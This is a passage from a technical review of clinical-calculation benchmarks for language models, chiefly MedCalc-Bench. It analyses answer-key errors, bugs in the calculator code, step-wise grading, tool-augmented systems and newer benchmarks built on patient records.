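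Corrected answers explain only part of the higher scores on version 1.2. Ye and colleagues estimate that the update replaced about 70% of the original test questions and annotations, and the new ones may be easier. A version's name also doesn't always identify its exact questions. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* that the test set circulates in three copies that differ on a few dozen rows.

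### The Stanford relabelling study

Ye and colleagues at Stanford wanted to know how much of the original answer key was wrong. Redoing all 1,047 questions would have taken too much physician time, so the researchers used a model to find suspicious answers and had physicians work through 50 of them.

The researchers first audited the official answers using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, with access to web search. For each question, the model received the official answer, the findings that GPT-4 had extracted from the note, and a description of the calculation, and had to decide whether the answer was clinically sound. The researchers ran it five times per question and counted an answer as a likely error only if the model rejected it in at least four runs. They flagged 279 questions (26.6%) this way, across 40 of the 55 calculators. One physician picked seven of the flagged cases in his own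 field and agreed with the model on all seven.

In the next stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro received only the note and the question, because seeing the official answer might have swayed it. It calculated the answer itself with web search and Python, and could also reply that the note lacked enough information or that the calculation made no sense for this patient. The researchers again ran it five times and generally kept an answer if at least four runs agreed. This produced new labels for 887 questions. Of these labels, 220 differed from the old answer by more than 5%, and another 66 marked the question as unanswerable. These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set.

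Three physicians who co-wrote the paper worked out 50 of the disputed answers themselves, in most cases without seeing either label. The new label matched the physician's answer in 37 cases (74%), and the old label did in 10 (20%).

Some of the mistakes in the old key are glaring. One question asks for the albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure of excess acid in the blood that adjusts for albumin, a blood protein. The note describes a diabetic man with dangerously acidic blood. Before the correction, his anion gap is

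$$136 - 101 - 5 = 30$$

which is far above normal. The note never gives his albumin, but GPT-4 had recorded his haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, as the albumin value. No living person has an albumin anywhere near that high. The program then calculated

$$30 + 2.5 \times (4 - 17.1) = -2.75$$

and this became the official answer. A model that replied that the albumin was missing would have been right, and MedCalc-Bench would have marked it wrong.

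Another question requires correcting a woman's sodium level for high blood sugar, although her blood sugar was dangerously low. The formula still produces a number, 139.392, but it has no clinical use.

Other disputes have no clear answer. Many notes cover weeks or months, and the question doesn't specify whether to score the patient on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge. Official conversion factors also change. Older US guidance converted methadone doses above 60 mg a day to morphine equivalents by multiplying them by 12, while the current guidance uses a factor of 4.7. For a patient on 70 mg a day, the result is either 840 mg or 329 mg.

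### How far the 27% can be trusted

The true share of wrong answers in the old key could be above or below 27%. Ye and colleagues describe 27% as a minimum because they left out the 160 questions on which Gemini's runs disagreed, and the old key may well be worse on those. But they also counted the old answer as wrong whenever the two labels differed, and the physicians sided with the old answer in a fifth of the disputed cases they checked. If that rate held for all 286 disputed answers, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set.

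Gemini 2.5 Pro did both the audit and the recalculation, so the close match between their results (26.6% and 27.3%) is weaker support than it looks. The model's five runs are likely to misread the same items of a scoring rule, and voting among the runs will not correct an error they share.

The researchers chose the 50 cases from those where the labels disagreed most, so the old key's 20% doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary questions. Only one physician scored each case. For whole-number scores below 20, the researchers counted a label as agreeing if it was within one point of the physician's total. This is reasonable given how often clinicians differ by a point, but it is more lenient than the benchmark's own marking.

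The physicians also disagreed with 13 of the 50 new labels. The new key is clearly better than the old one on these cases, but those 13 labels are still wrong or debatable.

### What the old key did to model scores

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four frontier models, with web search and code, on the 887 relabelled questions. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old answer key. The same answers scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new key, which puts all four models between about 79% and 92%.

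The old and new answer keys agree on only 601 of the 887 questions, so a model that matched every new label would score about 68% against the old key. The four models already scored close to that. Differences of a few points between strong models on the original benchmark are therefore very weak evidence of which is better at clinical calculation.

However, the new scores are probably somewhat too high. They exclude 160 questions, likely among the hardest, for which Gemini could not settle on an answer. The models also had the same kinds of tools that Gemini used to create the new labels, so they may have found the same web pages and made the same mistakes. Up to 7 points of each gain could come from the 66 questions where the new answer is that the score cannot be calculated, an answer that could never earn credit under the old key.

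### Errors in the calculator code

Many of the wrong answers in the Stanford study came from misread notes. Krohn-Grimberghe instead checked the programs that turn findings into answers, comparing all 55 with the original publications, MDCalc or clinical guidelines. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors, including wrong coefficients, missing criteria and misplaced cut-offs.

One error was a misspelling in the program for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for chronic illnesses. Mild liver disease is worth 1 point and more severe liver disease 3. The program stores each finding under a name and later looks it up by that name, but in one place the code has "liver_diease" instead of "liver_disease". The lookup finds nothing, and the program treats the patient's liver as healthy without giving an error message. Every patient with liver disease gets a total that is too low,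 and a model that scores such a patient correctly gets no credit.

A similar mismatch affects APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care. The program saves the patient's chronic organ failure or weakened immunity under one name and looks for it under another, so no patient gets the points for it. This error still lowered models' scores on Verified. Krohn-Grimberghe traced 10 of GPT-5.2's 58 remaining wrong answers to it, in a test that put the highest achievable score at roughly 95 to 97%.

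Even the program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds only three items, had errors. Ye and colleagues show a case in which the code counts one item twice. If it did that with the 4 points for speech given to the man who fell from the ladder, his total would be 16 instead of 12, which is above the scale's maximum of 15. Krohn-Grimberghe also lists the program's treatment of "not testable" responses as an error. Patients with such a response should get no total, so any program that always returns a number will be wrong for them.

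A mistake in a program that generates the answer key recurs for every patient with the relevant finding, so models can appear to have a specific weakness, for instance with liver disease, when the key is wrong.

Not all of the corrections are improvements. Krohn-Grimberghe changed the CURB-65 cut-off for blood urea nitrogen from above 19 mg/dL to above 20. The original rule uses 7 mmol/L, or about 19.6 mg/dL, so a reading of exactly 20 should earn a point, which the new code no longer awards. Another correction replaces MELD-Na, a score for liver disease, with its successor, MELD 3.0. This is a choice of version, and a question that asks for MELD-Na should arguably keep the older formula.

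### Correct answers from outdated rules

A program can also correctly apply a rule that doctors no longer recommend. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues compared the 55 formulas in Verified with current guidelines and had concerns about 16. The review is preliminary because only one person did it.

Guidelines have replaced four of the 16 for their main purpose, at least in the United States. One is the MDRD equation for kidney function, which multiplies the result by 1.212 for Black patients. In 2021, an American task force recommended that laboratories stop using equations that adjust for race. A model that used the recommended equation, which does not adjust for race, would be marked wrong.

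For other rules, the right version depends on the country. CHA2DS2-VASc estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, and gives women 1 extra point. American guidelines from 2023 keep that point, while European guidelines from 2024 drop it, so the same woman can score 2 under the American guidelines and 1 under the European ones. The benchmark's questions generally name the version, which makes the answer clear, but a hospital would still have to make sure that its software uses the version its doctors follow.

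### Training on the corrected answers

Developers also use benchmarks like this one to train models, and when the answer key is wrong, training rewards wrong answers. Ye and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions from the benchmark's training set. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes eight answers to each question and training makes the ones that match the key more likely. The only difference was that one copy trained on the original answers and the other on answers that Gemini had recalculated.

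Both copies of the model initially scored 28% on the 50 cases that physicians had worked out. Late in training, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recalculated answers averaged 51.9%.

On this test, 13.5 points is about seven of the 50 questions, and the researchers picked these 50 because the two keys disagreed on them. The published confidence interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, looks too narrow for so few questions. It seems to reflect how much the scores varied during late training rather than the uncertainty from testing on only 50 cases.

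The copy trained on the recalculated answers scored 8.7 points higher on all 887 relabelled questions, but the new labels served as the answer key, which favours a copy trained on labels from the same process. The fairest test uses an answer key that neither side made. On Verified, the copy with the recalculated answers led by 1.4 to 1.9 points, depending on the settings, and on version 1.2 it led by 0.2 to 1.1. Better labels helped, but the gain was small outside the questions that the researchers had relabelled.

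The copy trained on the original answers still improved by about 10 points on the physicians' cases. The original key had many errors, but most of its answers were right, which probably explains the improvement.

### Which weaknesses remain

With tools and a corrected answer key, the strongest models get at least four in five of these calculations right, so the claim that they fail a third or more is no longer supported. Several other findings remain valid after the corrections.

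Small models are still unreliable without help. The 14% and 32% for Qwen3-8B come from a recent release of Verified, so errors in the original key cannot explain them. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues got 28.7% from Qwen2.5-32B, an older but larger model, although they showed it only the first 120 words of each note. Mao and colleagues found a best score of 31.1% for untrained models on MedCalc-Eval. Its answer key doesn't depend on reading notes, though its strict marking may have lowered that score.

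Zhong and colleagues got their best results on physical measurements and laboratory formulas and had more trouble with findings in risk, diagnosis and severity scores, much as Khandekar and colleagues had with GPT-4. The newer system does arithmetic in code, so the remaining difficulty with scoring rules lies mostly in deciding what the note implies. Of its 146 wrong answers, 80 came from a finding that did not match the key. The other 66 came from the generated programs, including one that mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone because the word "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone".

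Some of those 80 may still result from errors in the key. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a 47-year-old man with chest pain who has diabetes and high blood pressure and takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. In the key, the prescription counts as evidence of high cholesterol, which raises his HEART score from 4 to 5. The model's answer left out high cholesterol and was marked wrong. But American guidelines recommend such a drug for most people with diabetes from the age of 40, whatever their cholesterol, so the prescription doesn't prove that his is high. The difference would matter little in practice, because both scores are in the moderate-risk category.

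High scores on MedCalc-Bench also depend partly on learning its conventions. When GPT-5.5 wrote the 55 programs without web descriptions or practice questions, they reproduced only 74% of the official answers, even with the correct findings as input. With both kinds of help, they reproduced 95%. Some of that improvement must come from fixing real mistakes in the formulas, but the practice questions also showed GPT-5.5 the benchmark's rounding rules and date format. Zhong and colleagues did not test their system on any calculator outside the 55.

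Models also do much worse when a task is less neatly set out. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) is a benchmark of 118 tasks with vague instructions. The model has to look up the patient's data in a database and use calculation tools. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.92% on these tasks. It scored 61.3% on MedCalc-Bench, even when graded against an answer key with many errors.

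## Experiments that locate the step at which models fail

To find out which step goes wrong, some researchers grade each step of the model's written answer separately. Others take a step away from the model, for instance by putting the rule in the prompt or having a program do the arithmetic, and measure how much accuracy rises.

### Marking each step

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, applied step-by-step grading to MedCalc-Bench. They removed 108 questions, mostly because of errors in the answer key, and kept 940. A language model from the company DeepSeek acted as judge and gave each answer four pass-or-fail marks:

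1. **Formula.** The model must use the right equation or scoring rule, with all its terms or items.
2. **Extraction.** Every value must match the answer key. A single mismatch fails the step.
3. **Arithmetic.** Each calculation must be correct, given the formula and values that the model used. The judge does not see the official answer here, in case it sways the judgement.
4. **Final answer.** The result must match the key.

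An answer counts as correct only if it passes all four. A model that made two mistakes about the man who fell from the ladder would therefore fail at extraction, even if the mistakes cancelled out and gave the correct total of 12. For a scoring rule, extraction covers both finding the relevant sentence and deciding which response it describes.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under this scheme. One of the answers that Wang and colleagues print shows how a model can lose marks this way. The patient's sodium was 127 mmol/L and his blood sugar was very high, at 527 mg/dL. The question asked for his sodium corrected for blood sugar with a formula from 1999:

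$$127 + 0.024 \times (527 - 100) = 137.2$$

The model instead calculated $127 + 0.016 \times 527 = 135.4$. It used the wrong factor and did not subtract 100 from 527. The two mistakes partly cancel, and the result falls within MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance, which accepts anything from 130.4 to 144.1. That range runs from a clearly low sodium to almost the top of the normal range.

Hidden mistakes like this may not explain the whole 19-point fall, because Wang and colleagues also tightened the tolerance. They describe a rule that requires an answer with two decimals to be within 0.005 of the key. The effect of this change is unclear, since the instructions they print for the judge allow reasonable rounding.

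The researchers also defined two statistics for comparing steps. Conditional correctness is the chance that a step is right, given that all earlier steps were right:

$$CC_i = P(\text{step } i \text{ right} \mid \text{steps } 1, \dots, i-1 \text{ right})$$

The first-error rate is the share of wrong answers in which a given step was the first to fail:

$$FE_i = P(\text{steps } 1, \dots, i-1 \text{ right, step } i \text{ wrong} \mid \text{answer wrong})$$

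Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets the formula wrong in 20, misreads a value in 10 of the other 80, and makes an arithmetic mistake in 7 of the remaining 70. The other 63 answers are correct. Conditional correctness is 80% for the formula, 87.5% for extraction and 90% for arithmetic. Of the 37 wrong answers, 54% first go wrong at the formula, 27% at extraction and 19% at arithmetic.

Both statistics exclude anything that happens after the first mistake. If a model recalls the formula on only a few questions, they measure its extraction only on those questions, which may be the easier ones.

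### Eight kinds of error

Wang and colleagues also had a model label wrong answers with one or more of eight error types. The examples here come mostly from their guidelines for human annotators:

| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | Leaving "recent surgery" out of the Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot |
| Wrong value extracted | Reading a heart rate of 76 as 176 |
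| Clinical misinterpretation | Reading "abdomen was diffusely distended" as no ascites (fluid in the abdomen) instead of mild ascites |
| Missing value | Completing a calculation without the patient's weight |
| Missed demographic adjustment | Forgetting to multiply by 0.85 for a woman in an equation for kidney function |
| Unit conversion | Treating a creatinine of 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL |
| Arithmetic | Adding 1 + 2 + 1 and getting 5 |
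| Rounding | Rounding so coarsely that the answer falls outside the tolerance |

Some of these are plain mistakes, but whether a reading counts as a clinical misinterpretation can be a matter of opinion. For example, gas can also distend an abdomen, so a careful doctor might not agree that the note implies ascites.

To check the judge, two medical experts and two students marked 46 answers themselves:

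| Step | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Extraction | 84.8% | 78.3% |
| Arithmetic | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Final answer | 95.7% | 97.8% |

The judge did about as well as a second expert except on extraction, the step that matters most for scoring rules. The figures are not corrected for chance.

The labels for error types are less reliable than the four marks. The students agreed with the experts more often than the model did on every error type that Wang and colleagues report. For arithmetic errors, the students agreed with the experts 96% of the time and the model 74%.

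The results also depend on which model judges the answers. In one test, three models judged answers that the tested model had worked out without running code. DeepSeek's model marked arithmetic as the first step to fail in 32% of the wrong answers, GPT-4o-mini in 17% and GPT-4.1 in 7%. Step-by-step grading can therefore reveal large differences between steps, but the exact shares are unreliable.

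### How small errors add up

The chance that a model gets every step right is the product of the conditional rates:

$$P(\text{all right}) = CC_1 \times CC_2 \times CC_3 \times CC_4$$

In the example with 100 questions, this is 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.63. The formula holds even if the steps are not independent, because each rate is calculated only on the questions that passed the earlier steps.

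The same applies to the items of a scoring rule. With 98% accuracy per item and independent errors, a model gets all 15 items of the NIH Stroke Scale right with probability

$$0.98^{15} \approx 0.74$$

To get all 15 right 95% of the time, it would need to be right on about 99.7% of individual items.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose every wrong item is off by one point and is equally likely to be too high or too low. Errors then sometimes cancel, but this only raises the share of correct totals from 74% to about 75%. The threshold makes a much bigger difference. The woman in the stroke example scores 6. If the question is whether her total is at least 6, the model is wrong about 12% of the time, because only errors that lower her total change the answer. If the cut-off is 15, the model is almost never wrong.

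Real errors are not independent, and multiplying the accuracies for individual inputs can give too pessimistic an estimate. In the system built by Zhong and colleagues, in which a small model reads the note and a program does the calculation, 97.47% of individual inputs matched the answer key. The calculators need six inputs on average, so if errors were independent, every input would be right in about 86% of questions, and roughly 150 of the 1,100 questions would contain an extraction mistake. Such mistakes led to only 80 wrong answers. Either several mistakes tended to fall in the same note, or some of them didn't change the result.

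Accuracy still falls as rules require more inputs. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system, built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, that chooses and runs calculators. The system got the right result 69% of the time for calculators with up to three inputs, 54% for those with four to seven, and 43% for those with more than seven. If every error were a mistake on a single input, independent of the others, 69% accuracy on three inputs would imply at most 37% on eight. Accuracy fell less than that, probably because some mistakes, such as choosing the wrong calculator, can happen only once per calculation.

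### Putting the rule in the prompt

Krohn-Grimberghe removed the recall step by including the formula for the severity score in the prompt, since doctors look these formulas up instead of memorising them. With this open-book prompting, GLM-4.6V rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on the 1,100 questions of MedCalc-Bench Verified, and GLM-4.7 rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275. Adding instructions on how to work through the problem made almost no difference. GLM-4.6V gained half a percentage point and GLM-4.7 lost one and a half.

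These gains are large, but they do not measure recall alone. Both models had access to Python, which probably raised GLM-4.6V's starting score. The rule text also came from MedCalc-Bench's own code and documentation, so it specified which version of a formula the benchmark used, along with other conventions that even a doctor with a perfect memory would have to guess.

To find out how high a model could score, Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong when given the rule and the extra instructions. GPT-5.2, which could also search the web and use tools, answered 140 of them correctly. Together with GLM-4.6V's 902 correct answers, that makes 1,042 of 1,100, or 94.7%. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the remaining errors to the benchmark and found 10 too ambiguous to settle. Counting all 29 as correct gives 97.4%.

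This estimate assumes that GPT-5.2 would also have answered the other 902 questions correctly, which nobody tested. The model would probably miss at least a few of them.

From these results, Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recall, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and only 3 to 5 to extraction. The arithmetic figure is the least reliable because it comes from the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2, which is probably better at reading notes as well as at arithmetic. Krohn-Grimberghe's analysis of GLM-4.6V's remaining errors found mostly a mixture of extraction failures and imprecise arithmetic, so some of the points assigned to arithmetic should probably go to extraction.

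### Adding retrieval and code

Wang and colleagues removed two steps at once with a system called MedRaC. It searches a library for the formula that best fits the question and adds that formula to the prompt. The model then extracts the values and writes a short Python program that computes the answer.

They also tested the system with one part missing. The scores match those for GPT-4o-mini elsewhere in the paper:

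| Version | Correct under step-by-step grading |
|---|---|
| Full system | 64.7% |
| No code | 53.1% |
| No formula library | 25.6% |

The model used the right formula in 46% of questions without the library and 93% with it. With the library, it answered 64.7% of questions correctly, so even when it had the right formula, it completed the rest of the question correctly only about 70% of the time (64.7% divided by 93%).

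This may be because MedRaC mainly reduces formula and arithmetic errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, it reduced formula errors from 757 to 170 and arithmetic errors from 426 to 74. Wrongly extracted values fell only from 301 to 237, and clinical misinterpretations from 305 to 223. The error labels are imprecise, but the judge's mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

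### Recalculating a model's answer

Another way to isolate a step is to let the model finish, then take the values it extracted and redo the rest of the calculation with a program. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, did this for SCORE2, an equation that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event. Its inputs are age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and two cholesterol values. European guidelines then apply age-dependent thresholds to place the patient in one of three risk categories. Some patients, such as those with diabetes, are assigned a category without the equation.

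The researchers tested 11 models on 30 vignettes, each in Portuguese and English. The prompt contained neither the equation nor the thresholds. The models extracted the six inputs almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99. (F1 combines the share of extracted findings that are correct with the share of true findings that the model extracted.) Yet agreement between their final risk categories and those chosen by three cardiologists was limited, with weighted kappas of only 0.40 to 0.69. Even GPT-4o, the best model, put a third of the patients in the wrong category. Ten of the 11 models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it.

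On the 20 of 30 vignettes to which SCORE2 applied, the models' own categories had a kappa between 0.15 and 0.61. When the researchers put the extracted values into a spreadsheet with the correct equation and thresholds, kappa rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for every model. The weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, improved most, from 0.15 to 0.87. Six models had the same kappa of 0.90, so the remaining disagreement may come from a few patients whom the cardiologists categorized differently from the equation.

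The models clearly read the vignettes well enough. It is less clear which later step failed, because the spreadsheet replaced several at once: recalling the equation, doing the arithmetic, applying the thresholds and deciding whether SCORE2 applied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often got the last step wrong, withholding SCORE2 in 55% of the cases where it applied.

Some direct evidence suggests that models have trouble with the thresholds. Three models gave a risk estimate for every eligible case, but their categories matched their own estimates in only 68% to 78% of cases. Even perfect estimates would not have prevented these mismatches. The published figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only 37.5%, but it seems to count cases in which the model gave no estimate.

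Doctors also find this task hard. Eight doctors who classified the Portuguese vignettes had a pooled kappa of 0.52, with individual values from 0.15 to 0.93. Six of the models sometimes confused the lowest category with the highest, which none of the doctors did.

The extraction results probably overstate the models' ability, because the vignettes were 100 to 200 words long and most of the inputs were plain numbers. On a list of other risk factors, such as obesity and a family history of early heart disease, F1 ranged from 0.58 to 0.82. Many items in scoring rules are more like these risk factors than like a cholesterol value.

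### Models that use calculators

A calculator should help models that read well but calculate badly. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025) compared three kinds of help on 48 tasks: looking up relevant text, running code, and using calculators built for each task. The task-specific calculators helped most, reducing wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT models and from 88% to 16% for Llama models.

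*AgentMD* describes a system that wrote a much larger collection of calculators, 2,164 in all, from medical papers and then chose among them. The system answered 87.7% of questions about patients' risk correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 without the calculators. The calculators were just over 85% accurate in quality checks, so a hospital could not use them without further review. Khandekar and colleagues point out that early tests of such systems used small or automatically constructed datasets.

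*RiskAgent* (2025) uses three agents. One chooses a validated risk calculator, another fills in the inputs, and a third reviews the result. With GPT-4o, the system scored 67.7% on the original MedCalc-Bench, according to Krohn-Grimberghe's survey.

Zhong and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they removed parts of one system while keeping the same small model, Qwen3-8B, and the same questions:

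| Version | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 86.7% |
| No extra training for the model that reads notes | 83.7% |
| No list of required inputs or worked examples | 79.2% |
| No calculator programs | 69.5% |

Good calculator programs improved scores far more than special training did. Qwen3-8B with the programs but no special training scored 14 points higher than a specially trained Qwen3-8B without them.

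All of these MedCalc-Bench results come from questions that name the calculator. Doctors often ask something vaguer, such as how likely a patient is to have a stroke. Zhao and colleagues wrote questions of this kind for cases that require several calculators, and for 62 cases in which the result of one calculator is an input to another. *MeNTi* (2025) had already introduced a system for such nested calculations. Zhao and colleagues included the NIH Stroke Scale among their 77 calculators but don't report its results separately.

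On these questions, MedRaC with gpt-oss-120b got 75% of results right when the question named a single calculator, 14% when a vaguer question required several, and none in the nested cases. Wang and colleagues had reported that MedRaC's search almost always found the right formula, even among 785, but that evidently depended on the question naming the calculator.

Zhao and colleagues' own system got 80%, 60% and 76% in the same three settings. Before running a calculator, it checks that every input is present, has an allowed value and is in the right unit, then compares the inputs with the note. Without these checks, its score on the nested cases fell from 76% to 65%.

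The kind of mistake also changed with the question. When the question named the calculator, over 90% of the errors that Zhao and colleagues counted were wrong values or wrong categories for a finding. When it did not, and the case required several calculators, almost 80% involved missing a relevant calculator or choosing an unsuitable one. These shares are rough because the researchers say they examined 50 cases by hand, but their table lists more than 2,000 errors.

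A model can use a tool badly even when it has access to it. On the vague database tasks of *MedMCP-Calc*, Claude Opus 4.5 chose 67% of the right calculators and found 71% of the required data, but only 34% of its results were correct. A gap this large is expected when each calculator needs several inputs. If a model finds each input 71% of the time, independently, it will find all the inputs for a four-input calculator only 25% of the time.

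Claude Opus 4.5 ran Python about four times per task, while GPT-5 hardly used it. Llama 3.1 70B ran it almost as often as Claude but got only 1% of results right. The researchers also trained a small model to look up every rule and run code for every calculation. Its share of correct results rose from 3% to 15%, still less than half of Claude's.

### Do these benchmarks only test recall?

Krohn-Grimberghe argues that MedCalc-Bench mostly measures whether a model remembers formulas and can do precise arithmetic, neither of which is a meaningful test of clinical ability. A doctor can be competent without being able to recite the formula for a severity score, but may not be if they take the wrong laboratory value from a patient's chart.

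In much of the evidence, scores rise sharply when the model receives the rule, and again when a program does the arithmetic. The same pattern appeared in the SCORE2 study, which used a different task. A low score on a benchmark without tools is therefore a poor predictor of how a model would perform in a hospital that gave it a calculator.

However, the argument is much stronger for equations than for scoring rules. Wang and colleagues report the two separately, all under step-by-step grading:

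| Model | Question type | Chain of thought | Worked example | MedRaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Equations | 43.9% | 54.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | Scoring rules | 43.1% | 62.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Equations | 43.4% | 67.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Scoring rules | 26.6% | 60.8% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Equations | 8.3% | 21.0% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scoring rules | 6.8% | 25.1% | 31.3% |

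GPT-4o still failed almost half of these questions with MedRaC, which supplies the rule and runs the calculation. This suggests that recall and arithmetic are not the main obstacles to applying scoring rules. GPT-4o did better with a worked example, which shows how to turn the words in a note into points. The rule alone may give the points for mild ascites without specifying whether a distended abdomen counts.

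The 51% probably understates how well GPT-4o can apply a rule it has been given. The judge was least reliable on extraction, where one disputed item makes the whole answer count as wrong. Writing a program may also be an awkward way to apply a scoring rule. A model can learn the benchmark's conventions from a worked example, as well as how to read a note, so not all of the advantage of providing one comes from better clinical judgement.

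Krohn-Grimberghe's 81.5% covers both equations and scoring rules, so it doesn't measure accuracy on scoring rules alone. If Verified has as many questions on scoring rules as the original benchmark, a model could score 81.5% by answering every equation question correctly but only 46% of the scoring-rule questions.

In Zhong and colleagues' system, the remaining errors were also mostly extraction errors for some calculators, including the Wells score, the HEART score, the Charlson index and FeverPAIN, a score for sore throats. All four are scoring rules that depend on judgements about symptoms, timing and medical history.

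For equations, the benchmarks mostly tested recall and arithmetic, both of which hospitals can leave to software. Scoring rules also require a model to decide which findings earn points, and a calculator can't correct those decisions when they are wrong.

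## Benchmarks on longer patient records and the effect of more reasoning steps

A typical MedCalc-Bench question names a calculator and includes a single patient note. A hospital record can contain hundreds of test results and dozens of notes, with the relevant ones unmarked. Several newer benchmarks use such records or set tasks closer to ordinary clinical work. They can test whether a model finds the right passage, keeps track of dates, or revises a diagnosis when a new result arrives. However, explicit rules rarely determine the answers to these tasks, so a low score is harder to interpret.

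### Where the correct answers come from

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines 87 tasks from 59 existing collections of clinical text in nine languages. About four fifths of the tasks use hospital notes or case reports, and the rest use online consultations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 95 models when tested without worked examples, at 44.8 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2, although it had scored 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

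The best model's 44.8 is an average of several different measures. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) incorrectly took it to mean that the model handled fewer than half of the tasks. For summaries and written answers, Wu and colleagues used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a model's text shares with a reference text. A good summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score, so a score near 100 is unlikely. The top score was 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another, 70.9 for classification, 34.7 for summaries and 9.9 for assigning medical codes.

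The labels in BRIDGE come from the original datasets. Experts wrote some, and others come from coded fields in hospital records, so answers are easier to check in some tasks than in others. Giving models five worked examples improved the scores of 91 models, probably in part by showing them each dataset's conventions. Asking for a chain of thought improved the scores of only 11.

*EHRBench* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes its correct answers from the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions coded at two American hospital systems. A language model picked out related pairs, such as high blood sugar and insulin, and the researchers kept only those that also appeared in a database of statements extracted automatically from research abstracts. They turned the pairs into 960,067 questions, most of them multiple-choice, about a missing diagnosis, a treatment or the patient's next diagnosis.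 GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 70.9% overall, 80.1% on treatments and 60.6% on the next diagnosis.

Even an ideal doctor could not answer every EHRBench question about the next diagnosis correctly, because two patients with identical codes can later develop different illnesses, whereas a scoring rule gives the same total for any two patients with the same findings. These questions also don't test whether a model can search a long record, because it is given only a short list of events that another model selected.

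*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) relies more on expert opinion. It released 25,174 notes on 3,437 emergency patients at an academic hospital. In some tasks, the model must predict what staff documented, such as the final diagnosis. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning gave the exact diagnosis code in 39.9% of cases and the right broad category in 45.1%.

In another task, the model receives a case one finding at a time. After each finding it rates, from −2 to +2, how much less or more likely each possible diagnosis has become. Two emergency physicians rated the same steps, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so a rating that differs from the consensus may still be defensible. Most models' ratings agreed fairly well with the consensus, with weighted kappas of 0.65 to 0.69. GPT-5.2 had a kappa of 0.68 with or without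 extended reasoning. Adding a physician's explanation of each finding to the prompt raised its kappa to 0.80, but some explanations nearly revealed the rating.

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes presented in stages. Medical students marked the answers against the MSD Manual, a standard reference work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The students therefore had to judge whether each answer, as worded, matched the manual.

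Given all the information in a case, every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*. But every model failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*. Any answer that was not completely correct counted as a failure. Accuracy was around 75%, according to Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models*. This is compatible with the high failure rate, because a model that is right on 75% of individual choices would get six out of six right only 18% of the time if its errors were independent.

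The study's overall measure, the PrIME-LLM score, can also be misleading. The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78. The score is the area of a five-sided chart with one axis for each kind of question. Because area grows with the square of length, a model with 80% accuracy on all five kinds would score only 0.64 if a perfect model scores 1.

Med Evidence Bench has the most checkable answers of the five benchmarks. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had physicians divide the ideal response to each question into criteria, 6,411 in all. Every criterion that contains a medical claim has a link to the passage that supports it, so a reader who disputes a mark can look up the evidence. The marks still depend partly on expert opinion, because physicians set the criteria's weights and decided whether the evidence applied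 to the patient.

Ten models earned at least 97.5% of the points on questions about guidelines. They earned 29% to 66% on short scenarios with a stated question, and 18% to 45% on real laboratory reports, where the model had to identify the problem itself. A safety-critical error cancelled all the points for a question.

On the laboratory reports, models earned an average of 77% of the points for identifying relevant information but only 39% for calculations. They weren't told which calculation to do, so a model could lose these points without making an arithmetic mistake. They earned 17% for matching the case to evidence, which required them to state the applicable rule and name a source. Every model did better at applying evidence (37% on average), so they probably lost some of the matching points by not naming a source. Two models scored higher when the researchers asked them for longer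 answers.

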